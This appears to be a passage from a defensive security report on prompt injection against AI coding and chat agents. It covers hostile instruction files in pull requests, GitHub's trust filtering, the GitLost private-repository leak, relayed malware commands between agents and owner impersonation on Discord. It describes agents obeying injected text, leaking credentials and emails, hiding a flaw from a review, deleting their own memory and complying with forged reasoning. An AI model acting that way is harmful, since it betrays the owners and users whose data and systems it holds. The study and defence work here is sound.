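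Isbarov and colleagues tested this route with GitInject, a tool that creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, sends an attack and inspects the result before deleting the repository. They tried eleven attacks, five times each, on workflows for Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cline. The attacker was always an outsider without write access, and the workflows ran without waiting for a maintainer's approval. Gemini's workflow needed a different trigger from the standard one to use its credentials on outsiders' pull requests.

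Some attacks put the hostile text in the description of an issue or pull request. Others put it in a file that coding agents read for project instructions, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude. The project's owner normally writes this file, but an outsider can add one to a pull request, and the workflow loads it before the review begins.

| Model | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through instruction files |
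|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in a description, but seven complied with both attacks in an instruction file. In one comparison, the same request from the same author for Gemini's API key failed all five times in a description and succeeded all five times in an instruction file, so the difference came from where the workflow found the text. The software had treated the file's location as evidence that the project's owner wrote it.

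In another attack, a pull request contained a security module with a deliberate flaw. Its instruction file said that a different team handled that kind of problem, and Claude left the flaw out of its review. Without the file, Claude reported the flaw. This attack steals no credentials and runs no commands, so limiting the agent's tools doesn't prevent it.

Changing the wording made no difference in a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of two attacks, all ten rewritten versions succeeded through the instruction file and failed through the description. The instruction-file attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other code-hosting sites. But on Hugging Face, the token theft also succeeded through the description, so the difference between the two routes depends on the platform.

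Five runs are too few to measure an attack's success rate precisely. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that succeeded all five times could have a rate as low as 56.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 may be safer than the other models, but two attacks are too few to be confident of that.

Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 combinations of attack, model and task in real GitHub workflows and compared the results with predictions from three simulated test suites. Fourteen combinations worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, the most accurate suite at finding them, predicted only four. The simulated machines lacked the stored credentials the attacks targeted. Live testing also exposed an attack whose outcome depended on the caller. It succeeded in all five runs from the repository owner's account but never started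 from an outsider's fork, because GitHub left out information the workflow needed to run.

### What an author check prevented

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against nine attacks that arrived by pull request. They also gave each defended workflow five ordinary review tasks to see whether it remained useful.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
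| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the repository's token on the runner | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files, the format used for instruction files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Combine those three defences | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Refuse pull requests from untrusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Combine the three defences with the author check | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

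Not saving the token is the easiest choice, since it blocked three attacks without impairing the ordinary tasks. The author check is an example of identity-tiered authorization, which means giving more or less access according to the class of caller or author. It was the only defence that stopped every attack on its own, including one that ran up the owner's bill by using a very long pull request to make the agent do a lot of work. Each such attack cost the owner an estimated $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7.

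The check got a perfect score partly because all nine attacks came openly from accounts outside the trusted list, and refusing those accounts was bound to stop them. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the check would not affect a hostile instruction file that someone had already merged. The suite also had no attack like RyotaK's edited issue or CodeAnt's moved cut-off, in which a trusted person starts the run and someone else supplies the text.

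Refusing outsiders also denies automatic review to the people whose code most needs it. A maintainer could approve each run instead, but Isbarov and colleagues point out that approval restores the original exposure. Before approving, the maintainer would have to read the pull request closely enough to spot a malicious instruction file, which is much of the work the agent was meant to save.

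## GitHub's trust levels for what agents read and who may approve their work

A project can run an agent for outsiders but hide their text from it, instead of refusing to run it for them. GitHub offers this in Agentic Workflows, which it began previewing in February 2026. A team describes a job in plain English, such as answering new issues, and an AI agent does it inside a GitHub workflow.

GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the company designed the product assuming an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't". The agent therefore never holds GitHub credentials. A separate program, the gateway, holds them and makes the agent's requests. The agent also can't change anything on GitHub directly. It proposes comments or pull requests, and after it finishes, other software checks the proposals against the team's limits, removes secrets and applies what is left.

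Integrity filtering controls what the agent reads based on who wrote each item and whether a maintainer has endorsed it, regardless of the item's wording. This makes it a form of identity-tiered authorization for reading. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, an article from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, argues that searching text for hostile instructions only partly works because attackers learn to rephrase them.

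When the agent requests a list of issues, the gateway fetches the list, works out each issue's trust level and removes those below a minimum before passing the list to the agent. The gateway logs each removal with the author's name and the reason, so a maintainer can find out why an issue is missing.

### The five levels

GitHub sorts issues, comments, pull requests and commits (saved changes to the code) into five levels:

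| Level, highest first | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits in the project's main code, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by the owner, members or collaborators; pull requests in a public repository that don't come from a fork; everything in a private repository; items by trusted bots and trusted users |
| Unapproved | Items by other contributors, including first-time contributors |
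| None | Items by people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Items by accounts the team has blocked |

The team can choose any of the first four levels as its floor. If the floor is "approved", the agent sees approved and merged items. If the floor is "none", it sees everything except items by blocked accounts.

If a team sets no floor, GitHub applies "approved" in public repositories and no filter in private ones. An "approved" floor would filter out nothing in a private repository anyway, because GitHub treats everything there as approved. That is reasonable insofar as only people with access can write there, but they can still introduce hostile text. The hostile ticket in AppOmni's ServiceNow test came from inside the company, and an employee can innocently paste a stranger's email into a private issue.

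GitHub recommends a floor of "merged" or "approved" for agents that review or change code, and "unapproved" for agents that sort issues from the community. It suggests "none" for jobs such as spam detection, as long as someone reviews the agent's output before applying it. A team that wants its agent to answer newcomers has to lower the floor, because the default hides newcomers' bug reports from the agent. Isbarov and colleagues' author check had the same drawback.

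### Blocks, refusals, trusted users and labels

The author's standing and the item's status give each item a starting level. The gateway then goes through these rules in order and uses the first that applies:

1. If the team has blocked the author, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, such as "needs-security-review", its level is none.
3. If the author is on the team's list of trusted users, the item is at least approved.
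4. If the item has an approval label, such as "human-reviewed", it is at least approved.
5. Otherwise, the item keeps its starting level.

Suppose a public repository has a floor of "approved" and uses those two labels. A stranger files an issue, and a maintainer marks it "human-reviewed". A contractor on the trusted list files another, which ends up with both labels. The third item is a pull request that the project merged before blocking its author.

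| Rule | Stranger's issue | Contractor's issue | Blocked author's pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | None | Unapproved | Merged |
| Blocked author? | No | No | Yes, so blocked |
| Refusal label? | No | Yes, so none | Not reached |
| Trusted user? | No | Not reached | Not reached |
| Approval label? | Yes, so approved | Not reached | Not reached |
| Does the agent see it? | Yes | No | No |

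The stranger's issue reaches the agent. The contractor's issue would have too, but it has a refusal label, and a refusal overrides both the trusted list and the approval label. Blocking the third author hides the pull request, but the merged code stays in the project's files, where an agent may read it.

Teams can also turn on a feature that lets maintainers raise an item to "approved" with a thumbs-up and lower it with a thumbs-down. If maintainers disagree, the thumbs-down overrides the thumbs-up. Anyone can add a reaction on GitHub, so the gateway checks the trust level of the account that reacted. By default, it must be at the approved level.

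The label rule checks only whether the label is present. A collaborator with the triage role, like the one in CodeAnt's attack, could apparently add the label to clear a stranger's text for an agent that changes code. The label also stays on the issue when the text changes, so a stranger could get a harmless issue approved and then edit it. None of the published rules would lower its trust level again.

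Merged pull requests have a similar weakness. A maintainer who merges one has accepted the code, which can't change afterwards without a new commit, but the author can still edit the description. Under the published rules, a stranger whose spelling correction was merged last year could rewrite its description today, and the new text would have the highest trust level. Both weaknesses are inferred from the rules and not from tested attacks. Comparing the time of the last edit with the time of the approval would address them.

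Filtering is also weaker before the agent starts, when a workflow can run setup steps that fetch data from GitHub. A simpler filter covers those steps. It applies the floor but not the labels or the lists of blocked and trusted users, so a comment by a blocked collaborator could reach the setup steps.

### The information-flow model underneath

GitHub Next built the levels on decentralized information flow control, an older method of tracking data through a computer system. Each agent and each piece of data has two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label, S, records which restricted places the data came from. The integrity label, I, records how far the data can be trusted.

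An agent may read an item if

S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I(agent)

and may write to a target if

S(target) ⊇ S(agent) and I(target) ⊆ I(agent).

The integrity half of the read rule produces the filter. We can picture each item as having one tag for each level it has reached. A stranger's comment has no tags, an approved comment has {unapproved, approved}, and a merged commit has {unapproved, approved, merged}. If the agent's floor is {unapproved, approved}, the merged commit passes because it has both tags, and the gateway removes the stranger's comment because it has neither.

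The secrecy half prevents leaks. Suppose an agent may read a private repository called "payroll", so the agent's secrecy label is {payroll}. A public comment has an empty secrecy label because anyone can read it. The comment's label doesn't include payroll, so the write rule forbids the agent from posting the comment, whatever it contains.

A small program called the reference monitor makes these comparisons without interpreting the tags. Separate programs called guards attach the tags. The GitHub guard, for example, tags a collaborator's comment as approved. To cover another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, GitHub would write a new guard without changing the monitor. This keeps the monitor simple enough to check thoroughly, but it also prevents the monitor from correcting a guard's mistakes.

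GitHub's trust model resembles Abadi and Fournet's history-based access control, which also restricts a program because of what influenced it. Their scheme lets the program continue with fewer rights, while GitHub's filter withholds the item from the agent without changing the agent's rights.

GitHub Next compares its approach with FIDES, another project that uses information-flow control for agents. CaMeL, the two-model design that Supabase suggested for agents that have to read everything, also tracks where data came from. It suits a support agent, whose job is to read strangers' complaints. GitHub's filter is simpler, but it protects an agent only from text the agent doesn't need to read.

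When the article appeared, GitHub enforced only the integrity labels. It tracked secrecy labels but did not yet use them to block anything, so the filter could not stop an agent from copying private data into a public comment.

### Trusted accounts in the wrong hands

GitHub Next concedes that the filter fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, because hostile comments posted from that account still count as approved. The remaining protection comes from the limits on what the agent can do after reading them.

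Attackers do get hold of such accounts. In October 2026, *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) reported that attackers were using stolen tokens to extract secrets from private repositories. Bots are vulnerable too. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys for GitHub Apps that still worked, some with administrator access. Anyone with an App's key can act as that App, so if a project trusts the App, the filter will treat the attacker's text as trusted.

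A minimum trust level of "merged" would hide a stolen account's comments from the agent, provided the thief can't also merge changes. Whether the thief can do so depends on whether the project requires a second person's approval.

### Bots that repeat an outsider's text

The filter always trusts certain bots, including Dependabot and Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant. This is safer than the "[bot]" exemption in Anthropic's action because it covers only particular bots that GitHub names. A team can add to the list but can't remove the built-in entries. The team could still block a bot's account, since blocking overrides everything else.

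Suppose a stranger's issue contains a hostile instruction. The issue has the trust level "none", so an agent that requires at least "approved" never sees it. A maintainer then asks Copilot to fix the problem, and Copilot quotes the issue in its pull request. Because Copilot is a trusted bot, the same words now count as approved. Under the published rules, the trust level depends on the author, the repository, the item's status, its labels and any reactions, but not on where the author got the text.

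This argument is based on the documentation, so it doesn't establish how often Copilot would repeat a hostile instruction. Copilot might leave it out, and the maintainer might notice it first. Dependabot is perhaps a clearer case, because its pull requests routinely quote the release notes of the library they update. Those notes come from the library's authors, who may have no connection with the project.

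Another example appears in GitHub's *feat* (2026), a July pull request in its own repository for Agentic Workflows. An automated workflow there posts comments through an account called gh-aw-bot, which GitHub lists as a collaborator. The account's comments would therefore count as approved even without a list of trusted bots. If such a workflow summarized strangers' issues, its summaries would reach agents that can't see the original issues.

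Under the information-flow model's write rule, an agent that accepts text with no integrity tags may write only to targets with no integrity tags, so its summary should also be untrusted. But the summary loses its original label when it becomes an ordinary GitHub comment. When another agent reads the comment, the guard works out a new label from the author's account.

GitHub avoids the problem for agents' stored memories by keeping separate branches of memory for runs at different integrity levels, as described in its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*. The specification also provides for metadata that identifies which workflow run created a comment or pull request. A guard could use that metadata to give a bot's comment the integrity level of the run that produced it. Dependabot's release notes would need a different rule, because Dependabot isn't an agentic workflow.

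### What GitLost leaked

In July 2026, Noma Security published an attack that made Agentic Workflows expose private data publicly. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that answered issues in a public repository and could also read the same organisation's private repositories.

The researchers filed an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. One of its questions was about the README file (a project's introductory notes) in a private repository. The agent answered in a public comment that included the file's contents. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent also posted the README from one public repository, and that another public repository in the test had no README.

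The private README was a few words long and the repository belonged to the researchers, but the agent could have posted anything else its token could read.

MCP Directory's *GitLost*, an article on a site about MCP tools, examines the workflow's published files:

| Setting | In the demonstration |
|---|---|
| What started the agent | Someone, or an automatic rule, assigned the issue |
| Permissions listed in the workflow | Read the repository's contents, issues and pull requests |
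| What the agent could write | A comment |
| Access to the private repository | A broader token that the researchers supplied |
| Integrity floor | Not set in the workflow file; the software filled in a value at run time |
| Limit on which repositories the agent could read | Also filled in at run time |

The agent could reach more than the workflow's cautious-looking permissions listed. By default, GitHub explains, an agent can read only its own repository and public ones. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that wider access requires a personal access token, which someone has to create and add to the workflow. The researchers had done so. The gateway kept this token from the agent as designed, but the agent could still use the token's access without seeing it. This is ambient authority again, since the token's permissions applied to every read, including one that a stranger had requested.

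Levi's *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* describes the problem as a mismatch between where the agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* had already covered a similar attack in May 2025, when an issue in a public repository led an agent using GitHub's MCP server to reveal private information.

### Whether the filter failed

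It isn't clear that GitLost defeated integrity filtering. A stranger's issue has a level of none, so the default floor for public repositories should have hidden it from the agent's GitHub tools. There are at least three ways the text could have reached the agent:

- The floor at run time was lower than "approved".
- The researchers filed the issue from an account that counted as approved, such as the repository owner's.
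- The workflow put the issue's text into the prompt without fetching it through the gateway.

The published settings don't show which of these cases applies. In the second case, the filter would have worked as designed, so the demonstration would not show that a real stranger could get through. The third case would be the most serious, because raising the minimum trust level wouldn't help.

Sources also disagree about who triggered the agent by assigning the issue. Levi says a GitHub automation did, while MCP Directory says the researchers did. Strangers can open issues but can't normally assign them. A stranger could therefore start the agent by opening an issue in a project that assigns every new issue automatically, but where maintainers assign issues by hand, one of them would have to assign it first. Levi reports that other triggers worked too.

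Another defence, GitHub's guardrails, clearly did fail. They refused some versions of the request, but Levi found that adding one ordinary connecting word made the model comply. MCP Directory thinks this word got the comment past the job described in GitHub's *Threat Detection*, which scans an agent's proposed output for injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious code before GitHub applies it. Levi attributes the change to the model and doesn't say which check let the comment through. Either way, a scanner looking for passwords would have been unlikely to stop a short README, since the text was harmless in itself and posting it was wrong only because of where it came from.

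In the demonstration, the output policy allowed the agent only to post a comment, but accepted any content in it, including text from a private repository. The secrecy rule is designed for that situation. Because the agent had read a private repository and the comment was public, the monitor would have blocked the comment without needing to evaluate its wording.

### GitHub's response

Several developers told the researchers that they had caused this themselves by creating a token with access to private repositories and giving it to an agent that answers the public. GitHub's documentation already advised teams to give agents access to as few repositories as possible. MCP Directory accepts this criticism, but argues that a demonstration has to set up the weakness it demonstrates, and that some real organisations have probably made the same choice because one broad token is convenient.

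The attack does need a configuration that GitHub warns against, and nobody has published a count of how many teams use it. But Hardy's compiler also needed a license, which the staff had a good reason to give it. A team that wants its agent to answer questions using several repositories also has a good reason to use this configuration.

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the note and did not reply to The Register's questions. Forkast reports that GitHub did update its documentation but published no security advisory or statement. The accounts may differ only because they date from different days.

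On 12 July, six days after Noma's post, GitHub merged the pull request in which gh-aw-bot had commented. The change lets a team opt out of default protections against moving private data to public places, either by exempting particular servers or, outside the product's strict mode, by turning the protections off altogether. The pull request doesn't mention GitLost, and the gateway's specification already contained the underlying settings, so the change isn't evidence that GitHub was responding to Noma. It does show GitHub moving from tracking secrecy to enforcing it. If the protections work as described, a team would have to opt out before its agent could do what Noma's did.

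### Why the person who asked can't approve

Filtering what an agent reads can't guarantee that its work is sound, so someone still has to review it. Many projects require at least one approval before anyone can merge a pull request, and GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own.

This is a form of separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. In a payroll office, for instance, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and the second clerk can catch the first one's mistakes.

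Copilot could have undermined this rule. Suppose a project requires one approval, and an engineer called Erin asks Copilot to write a change. Copilot is the author on record, so Erin wouldn't formally be approving her own pull request. If her approval counted, she could get any change into the project without a second person by having Copilot write it.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* closes this route. The approval of the person who asked for the change doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. In effect, GitHub treats Erin and Copilot as one party:

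approvals that count = approvals − those by the author or the requester

Erin's approval doesn't count, but her colleague Frank's does, so the project can merge the change if he approves it. The rule has no effect in a project that doesn't require approvals.

GitHub can apply the rule because it has a record of who gave Copilot the task. If Erin runs another company's agent under her own login, GitHub records her as the author, and the ordinary rule against approving one's own work has the same effect. But if her employer runs an agent under a service account and she instructs it through a chat program, GitHub records the service account as the author and may have no record of Erin's part, so her approval would count. The employer would have to pass on her name and enforce the rule itself.

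The requester can also be hard to identify. A reviewer who asks Copilot for a different change in a comment has helped shape the code, but GitHub's page doesn't specify whether that reviewer's approval still counts. In the July pull request, Copilot was working on behalf of a maintainer, but gh-aw-bot also told it to address review comments and run the checks again. When software gives the instructions, a rule that stops the requester from approving the work may not exclude any person.

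### Running Copilot's code before review

Projects normally test a pull request by running its code in a workflow, which may have access to secrets. By default, GitHub doesn't start workflows on Copilot's changes until a person approves the run. The workflows on the July pull request waited for this approval and were marked as needing a maintainer's action.

In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* announced a setting that lets a repository's administrators remove this approval step. Approval is still required by default. GitHub explains that waiting slows down testing and some teams will prefer speed despite the risk.

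The setting doesn't affect the approval needed to merge, but a later review can't undo everything that happens during a test. If Copilot follows a hostile instruction and changes a workflow file, the workflow could send a secret to a stranger within minutes, and the stranger would still have it even if Frank rejected the pull request that afternoon. GitHub therefore advises reviewers to check changes to workflow files especially carefully before approving a run. Administrators who skip the approval should at least keep valuable credentials out of the workflows.

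According to the same announcement, GitHub treats Copilot "like an outside contributor" when it decides whether to run workflows. Integrity filtering, however, treats Copilot's text like a collaborator's. Running unreviewed code is usually more dangerous than reading unreviewed text, which may justify the difference. But the difference in danger is small for an agent that acts on what it reads, so it would be more consistent for integrity filtering to treat Copilot as an outsider too.

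### When an agent operates the reviewer's account

The approval rule compares accounts. If Frank has given his coding agent his login and told it to deal with his reviews, the agent's approval comes from Frank's account, which is neither the author's nor the requester's, so it counts even though Frank has never seen the change. A thief with Frank's token could approve the change in the same way.

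Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 changes are harmful and that Frank catches 7 of those when he reads the changes himself, so 3 get through. If his agent approves everything, all 10 get through, but the project's history lists the same two accounts in both cases.

A more careful agent would catch some harmful changes, and might catch some that Frank would miss. But it may fail for the same reason as the agent that wrote the code. A hostile instruction file, like the one that skewed Claude's review in Isbarov and colleagues' test, could mislead both the authoring and reviewing agents, especially if they use the same model, and the review would then add little protection.

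GitHub could require a fresh proof of presence for each approval, such as touching a physical security key. An agent with only Frank's token couldn't provide that. Frank could still touch the key without reading the change, and would probably do so more often if he had dozens of changes to approve each day. A project can also give reviewing agents their own accounts and not count their approvals toward the required number. Frank could then get a useful second opinion from his agent without lending it his login, though he could still lend it to avoid reading the changes himself.

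## Experiments on how models treat claims about who is speaking

GitHub's approval rule is ordinary code that compares account names, so nothing anyone writes in a pull request changes the result. Many agents have no such code for the messages they receive. The software passes each message to the model with some indication of its source, and the model has to decide whether the sender is allowed to make the request.

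### One stream of text with role markers

A chat program displays separate messages, but the model behind it reads one continuous stream of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, explain that the surrounding software divides this stream with role markers, special pieces of text that show where each kind of message begins and ends. When Alice asks the payroll agent about her March pay, the stream contains these parts:

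| Role | Text in the payroll example | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The company's standing instructions | Follow it ahead of Alice's wishes |
| User | Alice's question | Follow it within those instructions |
| Reasoning | The model's own working | Trust it and act on it |
| Tool | The record from the database | Use it as information, never obey it |

The model's answers have their own role too. OpenAI also separates its system messages from those of the developer, the company that builds the application.

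A marker resembles a credential in that an outsider normally can't write a real one, because the provider's software inserts it. But it identifies a role, not a person, so Alice, Carol and a thief with Alice's password all appear as "user". An agent in a group chat may receive everyone's messages under that one role.

A database that rejects expired tokens does so whatever else the request contains, but a model has only learned from training to give some roles more weight than others. Anything else in its input can influence how much weight it gives them.

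### The order of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions take priority. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 and announced the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

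OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March, explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the higher level should win a conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with its predecessor and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". From highest to lowest, the levels are:

1. Root, for rules that come only from the Model Spec itself.
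2. System, for other rules that developers and users can't override.
3. Developer, for instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User, for the user's instructions and for defaults that the user can explicitly override.
5. Guideline, for weak defaults that the context alone can override.

If the payroll company's developer instructions forbid revealing other people's salaries, Alice's request for Bob's salary should fail. It should fail even if she claims to be the developer, since her message still arrives in the user role. But ranking developer messages above user messages doesn't help the model distinguish Alice from Carol, because both are users. The company has to tell the model which user is speaking, in a form that Alice can't imitate.

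Like the Model Spec, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior that the company intends training to produce in its Claude models. Anthropic says it "plays a crucial role in our training process". Neither document can block a particular request as a permission check in a database can.

An order of authority is harder to apply when an approval arrives through another agent. Suppose a salary agent may raise someone's pay only if Carol approves, and the payroll agent tells it that Carol has approved a raise for Bob. The payroll agent can't approve raises, so its message is only a report of Carol's approval. If the salary agent treats that report as the approval, anyone who can mislead the payroll agent can get a raise.

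Mowshowitz notes that the October Model Spec adds a rule against models getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. That rule applies to the agent sending the request. The agent receiving it needs a matching rule to check a relayed approval against something the messenger couldn't have written, such as an entry Carol made in the payroll system herself or a signed delegation.

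### Requests that come from another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models accept requests from another agent that they refuse from a user. The study used 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in versions dated from November 2024 to July 2025. Each model ran an agent with command-line access, and an attack counted as successful if the agent installed malware on a test machine.

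The attacks took three routes. In one, the user made the request directly. In another, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent found the hostile request hidden in a document. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which ran it. AppOmni's recruitment attack on ServiceNow also relied on one agent passing work to another.

For each route, the researchers tried six prompts, up to three times each. They counted a model as vulnerable if any of those attempts succeeded, so a vulnerable model might have refused 17 times out of 18. Counting each pairing of a model with a prompt separately gives a better idea of how often the attacks worked:

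| Route | Vulnerable models | Model and prompt pairs with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| From a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| From another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted every malware attack delivered through a document, and Llama 4 also resisted every direct request to run the malware. All three ran it when another agent passed on the command.

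The average increase in compliance was fairly small, from about 74% when a user sent the prompts to 81% when an agent did. It was much larger for the most cautious models. Claude 4 Sonnet complied with one of the six prompts from a user and four from an agent, and Llama 4 went from none to four. Some models complied less with agents, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 that complied with all six prompts from a user but only four from an agent.

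Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, and describe their setup as isolating that trust. But the instructions and the wording also changed with the sender. The receiving agent was told in its standing instructions that other agents would invoke it, which comes close to telling it to do as they ask. The user's prompts surrounded the command with odd spelling or heavy pressure to act immediately, and the first agent left this out when it passed the command on. A model that refused the user's version may have reacted to the suspicious wording, which the second agent never saw.

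A cleaner test would send the same bare command under the same standing instructions, once from a user and once from an agent. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a hostile request can get through when a second agent passes it on, but only weakly supports the explanation that models trust other agents.

In the direct test, five models recognized that the request was malicious and carried it out anyway, so identity wasn't the only problem. The researchers suggest that models treat having a tool as permission to use it.

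A follow-up with three of the models supports restricting the agents' tools. When the agents had only a network-testing tool, the direct and document attacks still worked. The relayed attack failed on all three models because the second agent extracted only the network address it needed. When the tool was a file-search program that could also run other commands, the relayed attack worked again. The sender was an agent in both cases, so the difference came from the tool.

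### Owners, strangers and a changed display name

Lupinacci and colleagues built their agents for the test and gave them short instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ran continuously and had email accounts, memory and access to Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break them. All six agents ran on OpenClaw. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6.

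Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner. The standing instructions identified the owner, but the agents had to apply the distinction themselves.

The agents often complied with requests from people who were not their owners. Doug and Mira ran commands, listed files and transferred data for non-owners, and refused mainly when a request looked suspicious. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's email, but when a non-owner asked for the contents of the emails instead, it sent them with that number and a bank account number included.

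In these cases, the agents judged whether a request looked harmful and paid much less attention to who had made it. That may be reasonable for a public chatbot, which is supposed to help strangers. It works badly for an agent with a private mailbox, where granting a request to see the emails is a breach unless the owner made it.

In the clearest test of identity, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and asked Ash for privileged actions. Anyone can change a display name, but Discord also gives every account a permanent user ID. In the channel where the researcher had already been talking to Ash, the agent detected that the user ID was still the researcher's and refused.

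The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation, and this time it accepted the name. It began preparing to shut itself down, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and let the researcher rename it and reassign administrative access.

So better evidence was available, and Ash had used it in the first channel, where its success seems to have depended on having the earlier messages to compare. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions, so that it has an ID to compare against in every channel. It would be safer still to compare the IDs in code, and offer the tools for deleting files or changing administrators only when they match, because Ash would then not have to decide whether it was talking to Chris.

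After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to tell Ash about an invented emergency and falsely accuse a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. The emails came from Ash's real account, so checking the sender would not have helped the recipients.

An attacker didn't always have to pose as the owner. One non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The non-owner could still edit the document, and Ash followed instructions added later to remove people from the server and try to make other agents shut down. RyotaK's attack on edited GitHub issues exploited the same weakness.

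### Attempts that the agents refused

Some impersonation attempts failed. One researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Neither agent believed the email. They then messaged the Discord account to ask for confirmation that it was still Andy's, and took the reply as proof.

The refusal was correct, but the proof provided almost no evidence, because a thief who had taken over the account would have given the same answer (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The two agents then reassured each other, which added little because both relied on the same account.

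The agents also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, including a photograph. That was sensible with an impostor, but a real owner who had lost the account would have had no way to regain control through the agents. Meta faced the same difficulty with people locked out of Instagram.

In another case, an agent refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake administrator tags to claim higher authority, describing the tags as ordinary text with no effect. This is a better sign because it suggests that the model can tell a fake tag from a real one. However, the requests were also plainly harmful, so the agent might have refused them without any tags.

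Doug also warned Mira that a researcher was sending both of them the same requests to move files. Mira had complied but agreed to stop. Agents that communicate can therefore spread warnings as well as attacks.

These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues didn't try to measure rates or record every failed attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents also had unusually broad access, including unrestricted use of the command line. The cases don't establish that Claude Opus 4.6 checks identity better than Kimi K2.5. Doug and Mira resisted an impostor and Ash didn't, but the impostors used different methods, and Doug and Mira obeyed non-owners in other cases.

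### When the style contradicts the marker

A conversational tone that fit its owner helped fool Ash. Ye and colleagues examined the internals of models to see whether style can outweigh even role markers, a problem they call role confusion.

The researchers built role probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model assigns to each piece of text. To train the probes, they placed each of a set of web passages inside the markers for five roles in turn. Because the passages were the same for every role, a probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

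They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The conversation included some of the model's reasoning, and the researchers changed the markers around it:

| Markers around the reasoning | Average probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| The correct ones | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| User markers | 85% |

The markers made almost no difference. Text that sounded like the model's reasoning registered as its reasoning even when the markers identified it as a user's.

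The result held for users' messages in a larger test with 200 real conversations and four open models. The researchers moved user-written text inside tool markers, which is roughly what happens when an email contains a hostile instruction. The probes still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

The probes also rated text as less like a system message the later it came in the stream, and adding system markers didn't change this. The end of a long set of company instructions may therefore carry less authority.

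To test whether this confusion affects behavior, the researchers added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests. The forgeries imitated the way each model reasons and concluded that it should comply. Without the forgeries, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With them, o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with between 17% and 52%.

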